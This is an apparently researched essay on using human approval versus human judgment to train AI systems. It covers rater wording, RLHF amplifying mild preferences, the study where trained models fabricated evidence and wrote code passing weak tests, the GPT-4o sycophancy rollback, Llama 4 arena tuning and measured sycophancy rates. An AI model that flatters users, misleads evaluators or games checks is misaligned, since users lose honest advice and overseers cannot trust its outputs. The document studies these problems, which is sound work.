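According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, research by Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024 and 2025) found that people often change their answers when they believe an AI will learn from them. They sometimes override their own judgments to teach the AI the norms they want it to have.

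For ratings of text, this could narrow the gap between what raters like and what they judge appropriate. A rater might enjoy a flattering response but choose a more critical one because she thinks an AI should give other people the critical one. CoVal's participants made a similar distinction when they ranked responses once by personal preference and once by what would be best for the world.

Knowing the purpose of the ratings could also distort them. A rater who thinks chatbots write too much might reject a long response to discourage length, even if she liked it and considered it the more appropriate one. Her rating would then reflect neither what she liked nor what she judged appropriate, but it would be used to train a reward model like any other choice. There is no available controlled estimate of how often this happens in ratings of AI responses, or of whether knowing the purpose reduces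 the preference for length or flattery.

The wording of a question can also imply the rater's role. Coyne distinguishes three such roles: applying the designers' views to new cases, providing evidence about facts or community standards, and helping to decide how the system should behave. "Which best fits company policy?" suggests the first role. "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" suggests the second. "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" suggests the third.

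By contrast, OpenAI asked raters to make sure responses were helpful, truthful and harmless, which left their role unclear. One rater might have applied what she took to be OpenAI's policy while another used her own standards. Coyne thinks this kind of confusion may partly explain why raters disagree so often. His argument is conceptual and he doesn't measure the effect, but the argument applies equally to asking raters which response is "more appropriate". Researchers who ask that question should specify whose standard they mean.

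### AI annotators

Changes in wording also affect AI annotators, though the size of the effect can't be used to predict how people would react. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compared several versions of a labeling prompt that were intended to mean the same thing. Rearranging the clauses changed the results by 8 to 28 percentage points, depending on the version used for comparison. Turning verbs into nouns changed them by 16.5 points from the original, while replacing words with synonyms made no significant difference.

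Question wording can also affect research on human raters when an AI model classifies what they wrote. The figures of 5.9 percent for style and 1.4 percent for sycophancy come from asking one yes-or-no question per factor about each explanation. Different wording might have produced noticeably different figures from the same explanations.

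## What happens when systems are tuned to approval

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into nearly constant behavior in the model. Suppose two equally good answers differ only in how much they agree with the user, and raters choose the more agreeable one 55 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives that answer a score advantage of about 0.20. A model that learned only to get the highest score would give the more agreeable answer every time.

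Developers usually limit this effect with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of the agreeable version by

$$e^{\Delta r / \lambda}$$

where $\Delta r$ is the score advantage and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. If the original model gave each version half the time, a weight of 0.1 would raise the agreeable version's share to 88 percent, and a lighter penalty of 0.05 would raise it to 98 percent.

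The reward model also scores responses unlike any that raters saw. Suppose raters compared answers of 100 to 300 words and tended to pick the longer one. A reward model that has learned to associate length with approval may give its highest scores to answers of 1,000 words, even though no rater judged an answer that long. The same could happen with agreeableness. If people's approval levels off near the agreeableness of today's chatbots, a reward model fitted to less agreeable responses might still give higher scores to responses beyond that level.

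Developers can catch this kind of overshoot by asking people to rate the new responses. This check helps less when raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, because training may then produce errors that the new raters also miss.

### Training that makes errors harder to spot

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF has this effect. Evaluators judged the output of small language models from before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. In a reading task, 35 people saw which of two answers to a question about a long passage the model had chosen, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

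The researchers trained the reading model once with a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes and once with a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments. They had too few human ratings to do the same for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset, which resembled the simple tests evaluators tended to write. The table gives percentages before and after training.

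| | Reading, arena votes | Reading, judgments of arguments | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output judged correct, in points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8 → 48.2 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong output that evaluators accepted | 46.7 → 70.2 | 41.0 → 65.1 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

After the model was trained, evaluators judged more of its output correct, but its accuracy barely improved. In the reading task, when the model had been trained on judgments of arguments, evaluators were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

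Wen and colleagues use "human approval" to mean the share of output that evaluators judged correct. But the evaluators reported what they believed was correct, not what they liked, so the experiment measures the gap between their judgments and the truth.

The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments were more consistent. The original model's arguments sometimes started by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators tried. One such program passed 26.8 percent of the dataset's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but its error was easier to find. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the results.

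### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that these results came from realistic training. They examined the code and found that the reading model received only the first few hundred tokens of each story, and the reward model received none of it. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, and in roughly 87 percent of cases the part the reading model received didn't contain enough information to determine the answer.

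A model in this position can learn to sound right, but it can't learn to answer correctly more often. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with arena votes, the model ended up choosing the same letter, either A or B, for about 98 percent of questions.

They then switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text had made a large difference. But the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return, which suggests that it also depended on the older model or its prompts.

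The replication covered one of the three setups and had no human evaluators, so it doesn't show whether people would find the corrected model's remaining errors more convincing. It doesn't challenge Wen and colleagues' finding that human evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, but it does raise doubt about whether ordinary RLHF would have caused this. Their reading experiment is better evidence about a narrower case, in which neither the model nor the reward model has the information needed to find the right answer.

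The programming experiment has similar problems. Its code cut off about a third of the prompts, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The reward also came from automated tests, so the experiment shows how training can teach a model to exploit weak checks, not how it amplifies a preference in human ratings.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They add that this has already happened in products, though the feedback came from users, not paid annotators.

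### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. The blogger Simon Willison quoted one of the model's responses to a user, which described a business selling excrement on a stick as "genius".

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the company combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which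 had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can favor agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift.

Most of the tests before release did not reveal a problem. The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test prompts. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users and compared their clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. The results suggested that the users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

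Some of the expert testers who talked with the model at length said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favorable numbers, and released the update because users seemed to like it. It later said this was "the wrong call".

On the night of Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a temporary measure. On Monday it started returning everyone to the previous version of the model, which took about a day. According to Willison, the new prompt included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The old one had included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", and some observers blamed that phrase, but OpenAI later said it wasn't the cause.

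OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to treat personality and honesty problems as reasons to block a release, and to give expert testers' impressions more weight. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI had said in its first account that it would revise how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily.

These accounts show that favorable user feedback didn't prevent a release OpenAI soon regretted. They are weaker evidence that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the problem. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't publish a comparison of the update with an otherwise identical model trained without those ratings.

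### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also deliberately tune a model to win votes. When Meta released its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025, its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd*, advertised a Chatbot Arena rating of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, which was different from the version people downloaded.

Three days later, the site's operator, LMArena, published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's matchups. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made clearer that the model had been customized "to optimize for human preference". It also changed its rules and added the public version to the ranking. The public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

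Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be near the top. He added that the public version had no such tuning (interview excerpted in Willison, 2025).

Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions' answers to the same prompts. Besides being wordier, the experimental version was more enthusiastic and engaged more actively with the user in at least 95 percent of pairs. It was also less formal and somewhat worse at following the format a user asked for.

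These differences are much larger than the preferences in arena votes. In the 2024 sample that Findeis and colleagues analyzed, the wordier answer won only about 58 percent of the time. Arena later reported that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. The experimental version had these features in nearly every pair, as one would expect if training had amplified a mild preference. However, Meta didn't publish its tuning method and may have written the style into the training examples instead of learning it from votes.

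The experimental version dropped in Arena's ranking when Arena adjusted for formatting, length, emojis and emotional tone. Style probably accounted for part of its success, although such adjustments can also discount real quality.

### What product data can reveal about raters

Product data have an advantage over most studies of paid raters because they record how people respond to answers about their own problems. The GPT-4o case also shows how user feedback can enter training and release decisions.

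Product tests usually compare whole updates. The users who tried the new GPT-4o also got fresher data and changes to memory, so they may have liked the update for those reasons and tolerated the flattery. To isolate the effect of flattery, OpenAI would have had to give some users a version that differed only in how much it flattered them.

Like arena votes, the measurements record approval but not judgments of appropriateness. Even someone who returns to a chatbot every day may find it useful or may have become dependent on it. OpenAI's experts and its test users reacted differently to the update, but they were different people answering different questions, so the contrast doesn't measure a gap between approval and judgment.

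Companies could measure that gap by occasionally asking a random sample of users both questions, since people who volunteer feedback may not be typical.

### Sycophancy in 2026

A year after the rollback, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) estimated how common sycophancy is in everyday use. The company started with a million conversations with its model Claude from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, each with a different user, the user asked what to do about something in their personal life. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position under pressure, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

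The grader found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations. The rate was 25 percent in conversations about relationships and 38 percent in those about spirituality. Relationship conversations made up 12 percent of the sample, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Typical cases included agreeing that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, and helping a user find romantic meaning in ordinary friendliness.

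Anthropic attributes the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations partly to pushback from users. Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations where users objected to its advice, compared with 9 percent of the others. Users objected in 21 percent of relationship conversations and 15 percent of conversations on other topics. But at those average rates, the extra objections would raise the rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations by only about half a percentage point. Most of the difference must have another cause, such as the one-sided accounts that Anthropic also mentions, or objections having a stronger effect when the subject is a relationship.

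To reduce the problem, Anthropic wrote artificial relationship scenarios that included the kinds of pressure it had observed. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. This part of the training rewarded responses for following those principles rather than for winning users' approval.

Anthropic then gave the new models the beginnings of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, and had them continue as if they had written the previous replies themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and the rate also fell on other topics. The test used only difficult conversations that users had chosen to share, so it doesn't show that the 25 percent rate in ordinary use was halved. Anthropic also notes that many things changed between the models,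 so it can't say how much the new training contributed.

The 9 percent figure depends on how the grader distinguished support from sycophancy. Anthropic checked only a small number of the grader's decisions by hand. The figure also doesn't measure whether users liked the sycophantic replies, so it can't show that approval produced them.

### Agreement without a reward for it

Models might become sycophantic even if nobody rewards agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) proposes a mathematical model of how this could happen. This explanation would be especially useful if, as Conlon and Schwardmann suspect, developers have little to gain from making chatbots more agreeable.

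In the model, a company advertises how reliable its AI is, but the AI may be less reliable on the user's topic. The user can't tell directly, so she judges its reliability from its answers. An honest AI combines her existing estimate with its own evidence:

$$\text{answer} = \text{her estimate} + b \times (\text{evidence} - \text{her estimate})$$

The weight $b$ is between 0 and 1, and is higher when the evidence is more reliable. Suppose she expects a renovation to cost $100,000 and the evidence points to $200,000. If $b$ is 0.3, the honest answer is $130,000. An AI as reliable as advertised, with a $b$ of 0.97, would say $197,000.

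Reliable AIs therefore give bolder answers. A company that wants to appear reliable has a reason to train its AI to exaggerate, which is the opposite of sycophancy. With these weights and no checking, the best answer for the company's reputation is about $154,000. If users check a quarter of all answers at random, it falls to about $136,000, and if they check every answer, to about $132,000, so checking weakens the incentive to exaggerate but never removes it.

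The result can reverse when users check surprising answers more often. Checks tend to hurt the less reliable AI, even when it is honest, because its answers are usually farther from the truth. The company can avoid some checks by moving answers closer to what users already believe. In Cheng and Reshidi's example, the chance of a check rises from zero for a completely expected answer to nearly 25 percent for a very surprising one. The best policy is sycophantic in about 85 percent of cases and exaggerates in the rest.

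In that example, a single check of an honest answer lowers the user's log odds that the AI is as good as advertised by 9.6 on average, which is like dividing the odds by about 15,000. Few real users would conclude so much from one fact-check, but the result doesn't require such a large drop. If users check almost no expected answers and nearly all others, an advertised weight of 0.78 is enough, and a check then divides the odds by only about 1.7.

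The theory predicts that sycophancy varies by topic. It should fade where the AI is nearly as reliable as advertised. It should also fade where the AI knows almost nothing, because honest answers would cluster so closely around users' beliefs that they would reveal how little it knows. Anthropic's figures can't be used to test this prediction. Its grader counted excessive praise and giving in to pressure as sycophancy, along with shifted answers. Many spiritual questions also have no answer to check, and Anthropic didn't measure how often users checked the answers they got.

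The model is also purely theoretical. It assumes that the company commits to a policy, and that users know the policy and update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. It doesn't describe what happened with GPT-4o, where users' clicks may have rewarded agreement directly.

Uneven checking could bias ratings too, although Cheng and Reshidi don't model raters. Suppose 30 percent of answers are wrong, whether or not they agree with the rater, and she checks 10 percent of those that agree and 50 percent of those that don't. She would find errors in 3 percent of the agreeing answers and 15 percent of the others. Her ratings would favor agreement even if she didn't enjoy being agreed with, and a reward model would learn that preference. Caprini and colleagues' planned experiment could help separate the effect of uneven checking from that of enjoying agreement, because half of its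 participants learn the correct answer before they rate and so have nothing to check.

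## Whether approval or judgment should guide AI behavior

OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update even though the users who tried it liked it. The company had decided that users' approval shouldn't determine how its model behaves. Another possible guide is what the same users say when asked how an AI should respond.

Suppose a woman asks an AI system to review her plan for a houseplant subscription. She makes $6 on each monthly box and subscribers stay for six months on average, so each earns her $36 before advertising. She expects to spend $60 on advertising to attract each one, so the plan loses $24 per subscriber. The system praises her branding, calls the plan ready for investors and doesn't mention the loss. She gives the review five stars. But when someone asks her how an AI adviser should treat a business plan, she says it should be frank about weaknesses.

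### The case for judgment

The argument for training on her second answer has two premises:

1. An AI should act as people would endorse.
2. A considered answer about whether a response is correct or fitting is closer to what people would endorse than their approval in the moment.

If both are true, developers should ask raters for judgments.

The first premise doesn't specify whose endorsement matters, or when. The founder may want encouragement tonight, a frank review before she spends her savings, and a profitable company in five years. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered in this way and finds it unclear which layer should have authority. People also form preferences partly through their dealings with AI, so a system could gain endorsement by changing what they want. If a year of flattery convinced the founder that advisers should above all be supportive, she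 would endorse the flattering review, and the first premise would give no reason to object. The premise needs a limit on how people come to endorse something, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that there is no obvious way to separate legitimate changes in people's values from illegitimate ones.

Some evidence supports the second premise. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to analyze more than 500,000 interactions with Claude that users had marked thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average when Claude's replies could distort their beliefs, values or actions. But they did so much less often than average when there were signs that their actions had actually been distorted. Some users, for example, had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted,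 then regretted it and said "it wasn't me".

The low ratings are partly a result of the method, since regret was one of the signs the classifier looked for. But users who had adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings. They would presumably have judged the replies correct too, so asking for their judgment wouldn't have helped.

The conclusion also applies only to considered judgments. A rater who spends ten seconds deciding which response is more fitting has given a judgment, but not a considered one. In one experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators didn't notice that researchers had swapped their preferences. The paper recommends, among other remedies, that raters state their criteria before they choose. The founder could first list what a useful review would tell her, then check the review against her list.

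Broader criteria also don't guarantee that a reward model will counteract users' preferences. *Who's in Charge?* also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to write 3,600 artificial conversations that invited an AI to take over a user's thinking, and kept the 360 most likely to lead an AI to do so. They then sampled 32 responses to each conversation and used the reward model to select the best one. The selected responses supported such takeovers about as often as responses chosen at random. The broader criteria may have removed the preference for takeovers seen in users' clicks, but they didn't produce a preference against them.

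### Objections to relying on judgments

People can make up judgments on the spot, just as they can make up preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 out of 100 for harm, then gave 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Such contradictions don't just average out. Annotators who contradicted themselves less than the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the others. Part of this gap may arise because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. Even so, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts.

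This is a reason to collect judgments more carefully, but not a reason to prefer approval, which also varies from one occasion to the next. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers discard or discount answers with no opinion behind them, fix questions that confuse people, and be cautious in interpreting answers people construct on the spot. Careful collection won't remove every bias, though. For instance, an assertive tone can make raters overlook errors even when their task is to find them.

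The founder may also have said "frank" because that is what a serious businesswoman is supposed to say. A researcher could test this by having her choose, before she sees any review of her next plan, whether a frank or an encouraging adviser will actually read it. Choosing the frank one would be good evidence that she meant what she said. If she chose the encouraging one, the result would be harder to interpret, because she might value frankness in general but not want it at the time.

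Another objection is that approval contains information that judgments lack. The founder knows better than any accountant whether she understood the review and whether it was respectful. An accurate review does her little good if she can't follow it or feels so humiliated that she closes the window. Her five stars may be partly for a clear layout or a useful comment on packaging, but one rating doesn't show which parts she liked. Developers could ask her separately whether the review was clear and respectful, though her general impression would influence those answers too.

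A third objection is that overriding what users like is paternalistic. Whether it is depends on whose judgment replaces the user's approval. A system that is frank because the founder asked for frankness is following one of her own answers over another. If it is frank because company staff think founders need it, the staff are deciding what is good for her. Even then, she is free to launch the business after a frank review, while a flattering one leaves out a fact she needs for the decision. The charge of paternalism is more serious if she explicitly asks for a pep talk and the system insists on giving her a critical review.

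### Three reasons to listen to a rater

Coyne's three roles for annotators help explain why the same gap can call for different responses. In the first role, extension, raters stand in for the system's designers, who can overrule any answer they disagree with. The designers should choose raters who predict their views well, and can test applicants on examples that the designers have already labeled. For InstructGPT, OpenAI tended to turn away applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75 percent of the time.

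In the second role, raters supply evidence that could change the designers' minds. For a factual question, such as whether the houseplant plan loses money, developers need raters with relevant knowledge. For a question about community standards, such as whether a remark about the founder's inexperience is offensive, they need a representative group. They should also keep a record of how that group's answers split, because a 60 to 40 split shows how divided the community is.

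The third role is authority. A randomly chosen, representative group decides how the system should behave, somewhat like a small legislature, and the company agrees to be bound by its decision. Coyne recommends this for political controversies, such as whether an AI should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. The election had a winner, but whether an AI should refuse to discuss it is a question about democratic legitimacy.

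The table applies the roles to the flattering review. The questions are invented, but they follow the wording that Coyne suggests for each role.

| Rater's role | Question about the review | If she likes the review but answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Does it fit the company's policy on advice? | Her taste differs from the policy, and only the policy counts |
| Evidence about facts | Given what you know, is it right about the plan's finances? | Her liking is a poor guide to its accuracy |
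| Evidence about community standards | Would most business owners find it acceptable? | People may enjoy reviews that their community considers unacceptable |
| Authority | Should an AI adviser be allowed to give a review like this? | The people entitled to decide have given conflicting signals |

The last case is the most awkward for a developer. If the group has authority, the developer can't just pick the more convenient answer and would have to ask the group which one should be binding.

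Mixing the roles can also mislead the public. Suppose a company removes raters who disagree with its staff, then says that representative raters chose its system's behavior. The staff would still control the result, but the raters would appear to share responsibility for it. Coyne therefore considers authority incompatible with extension, though not with evidence. For example, people accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because jurors are chosen at random.

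One annotator has no authority over how a system treats everyone else. The founder has a stronger claim to decide how it treats her, but Coyne's framework concerns annotators and doesn't cover users' control over their own conversations.

### Accuracy and honesty as fixed requirements

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, would take some questions away from raters altogether. They want AI systems to be as competent as possible, where competence means solving the user's actual problem, but only within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. In the notation of constrained optimization, the system should choose

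$$\max_{r} \; \text{competence}(r) \quad \text{subject to } r \text{ being accurate, honest and lawful}$$

where $r$ is a response. This differs from adding up scores for each quality. If a comforting lie earned 5 points for motivating the user and lost 3 for dishonesty, a total score would favor the lie. Under the constraint, the lie isn't an option, however much good it might do. If no response meets all the requirements, the system declines.

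Each requirement can be tested without relying on popularity. For example, developers can measure accuracy with forecasting scores, and honesty by checking whether a model's stated confidence matches its internal probabilities. Kazeev and Phan would judge a business plan by whether the business is viable, using a measure fixed in advance. The measure depends on the founder's goal, so a hobby that should pay for itself needs a different one from a company seeking investors. The flattering review fails because the plan isn't ready for investors, regardless of the founder's five-star rating or her stated wish for frankness.

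They also rule out deceiving people for their own good. An adviser convinced that the houseplant business is doomed might hide its promising features to make her give up sooner. A system trained only on outcomes could learn to do this because the deception works. Kazeev and Phan call sycophancy and paternalism "mirror images" because one deceives people to win approval and the other to improve their lives.

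However, outcomes are hard to use for training. The business might take two years to fail, or it might succeed through luck. If she follows good advice and never starts it, there is no outcome to observe. Kazeev and Phan accept that developers will often need proxies. They also accept that complete honesty isn't commercially realistic, and settle for a standard of honesty higher than the surrounding society's. Their system would write a persuasive sales pitch but wouldn't invent a customer testimonial.

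Critics may object that these requirements reflect one culture's values. Kazeev and Phan grant that their defense belongs to a tradition, but reply that we can check a claim about the world against the world, while we can only count how many people hold a view about gender roles. This reply supports requiring accuracy better than it supports putting honesty above kindness, which no measurement can settle. They defend that priority partly by saying that people want accurate and honest AI when they reflect on it. So although raters wouldn't set the requirements case by case, the argument for them still relies on people's considered judgments.

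### Negotiated standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject approval as the goal, but they want the people affected to negotiate the standards. Different systems would have different standards, as a tutor and an accountant do. A general assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant, which includes respecting a person's deeper values as well as her immediate requests. It should also help with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer. The houseplant reviewer would tell the founder about the loss, because she wants a working business, but it wouldn't tell her whether the business is worth leaving her job for.

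On this view, most ratings are already judgments of a limited kind. A rater who compares responses for harmlessness is applying a standard rather than reporting what she would want as a user. Preferences are useful clues to such standards but shouldn't be the goal. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, which builds on this critique, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on "preferences" instead.

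Negotiation also includes people whom a user's rating leaves out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most would say yes, but their answers don't account for the stories' writers, who might reasonably deserve a veto. Similarly, if the founder plans to show her review to investors, the investors have an interest in whether "ready for investors" is true.

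Kazeev and Phan object that negotiators can build their own bad values into the standards they agree on. Where bribery is normal, the parties might agree on an assistant that helps arrange bribes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a possible safeguard, which is to justify standards to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. People who lose out because they can't pay bribes would then have grounds to object. But someone must decide which objections are reasonable, and that decision may be as contentious as the original standard.

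The parties may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose using standards that people *would* agree to, and letting people run their own systems where a disagreement has little effect on others. The first proposal gives considerable power to whoever predicts what people would agree to.

### A defense of preferences

Defenders of preferences can answer that the founder liked the flattering review only because she believed it. If she had known that the plan loses $24 per subscriber, she would have preferred the frank review, much as the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study lowered their ratings once they learned what they had bought. On this view, satisfying her *informed* preferences leads to the frank review without an outside standard.

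They can also ask what could justify a standard that leaves everyone worse off in their own eyes. Suppose a rule requires every review to list every flaw, and the founder, her investors and the developer would all rather have a short review of the main ones. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss, makes this argument precise. It assumes that each person's preferences and the AI's own are consistent enough to be written as numerical utilities, that everyone holds the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. The AI's utility for an outcome $x$ must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

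$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

If people have consistent preferences and shared beliefs, an AI whose choices don't fit any such sum either has inconsistent preferences itself or sometimes fails to prefer what everyone prefers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that real people often can't rank two options, and that the theorem doesn't show how to compare one person's gain with another's loss. Deciding how much weight to give each person takes a moral argument. Informed preferences also give no clear answer when a person's values change. Five years of running a business might lead the founder to care more about independence than profit without making her any better informed about her old values. Kazeev and Phan concede that asking people what they would prefer if a belief turned out to be false improves on ordinary ratings, but they object that people's existing beliefs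 still influence the answer.

The defense works for the houseplant plan, because her informed preference, her judgment and both kinds of standard all favor telling her about the loss. The positions lead to different answers if she already knows about it. Suppose she says, "I know the numbers don't work. Just tell me it's brilliant tonight." Her informed preference is for praise, so a defender of preferences would give it. Someone who relies on judgment would ask whether she thinks an adviser ought to comply with such requests. Kazeev and Phan's system could praise her persistence and her branding, but couldn't say the plan is sound. For Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the answer would depend on what people had agreed an assistant may say on request.

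### Content by judgment, style by approval

One compromise is to use judgment to decide a response's content and approval to decide its style. Coyne partly supports this, since he recommends splitting ratings into separate qualities and handling each differently. But he would leave style mainly to the company, because no fact determines the right tone and the company has a stake in how its product sounds. The company could still let users decide.

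For the founder, the process could work as follows:

1. People who understand small businesses list what the review must convey, including the loss per subscriber, its cause and the plan's real strengths.
2. The system writes several reviews that convey all of these points but differ in warmth, length and layout.
3. The founder picks the one she likes best.

Coyne acknowledges that separate ratings leave developers to weigh one quality against another. Judging content first removes the need to weigh it against style, because a pleasant tone can't make up for a review that failed on content.

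The division fails when a change of style alters what the reader believes. "You may want to revisit your advertising budget" is gentler than "You will lose $24 on every subscriber", but it also suggests a smaller problem. A review can also state the loss but make it easy to miss by putting it after six paragraphs of praise. The AI grader in *Who's in Charge?* sometimes classified two responses with the same advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". *Who's in Charge?* lists this as a limitation of the grader, but such a phrase can change the meaning of the advice. It acknowledges the founder's taste when it follows a suggestion about the logo, but implies that the arithmetic is a matter of opinion when it follows the warning about the $24 loss.

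Developers could check for this by showing different versions to different readers and asking each reader what the plan's main problem is and how serious it seems. If the answers differ, the versions differ in content, and raters' judgment of which is more appropriate should decide between them. Some features that researchers usually count as style, such as assertiveness and length, would often change readers' answers.

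Tone can also make a response inappropriate. A cruel answer to the woman whose father died of a stroke would be inappropriate even if some raters liked its bluntness.
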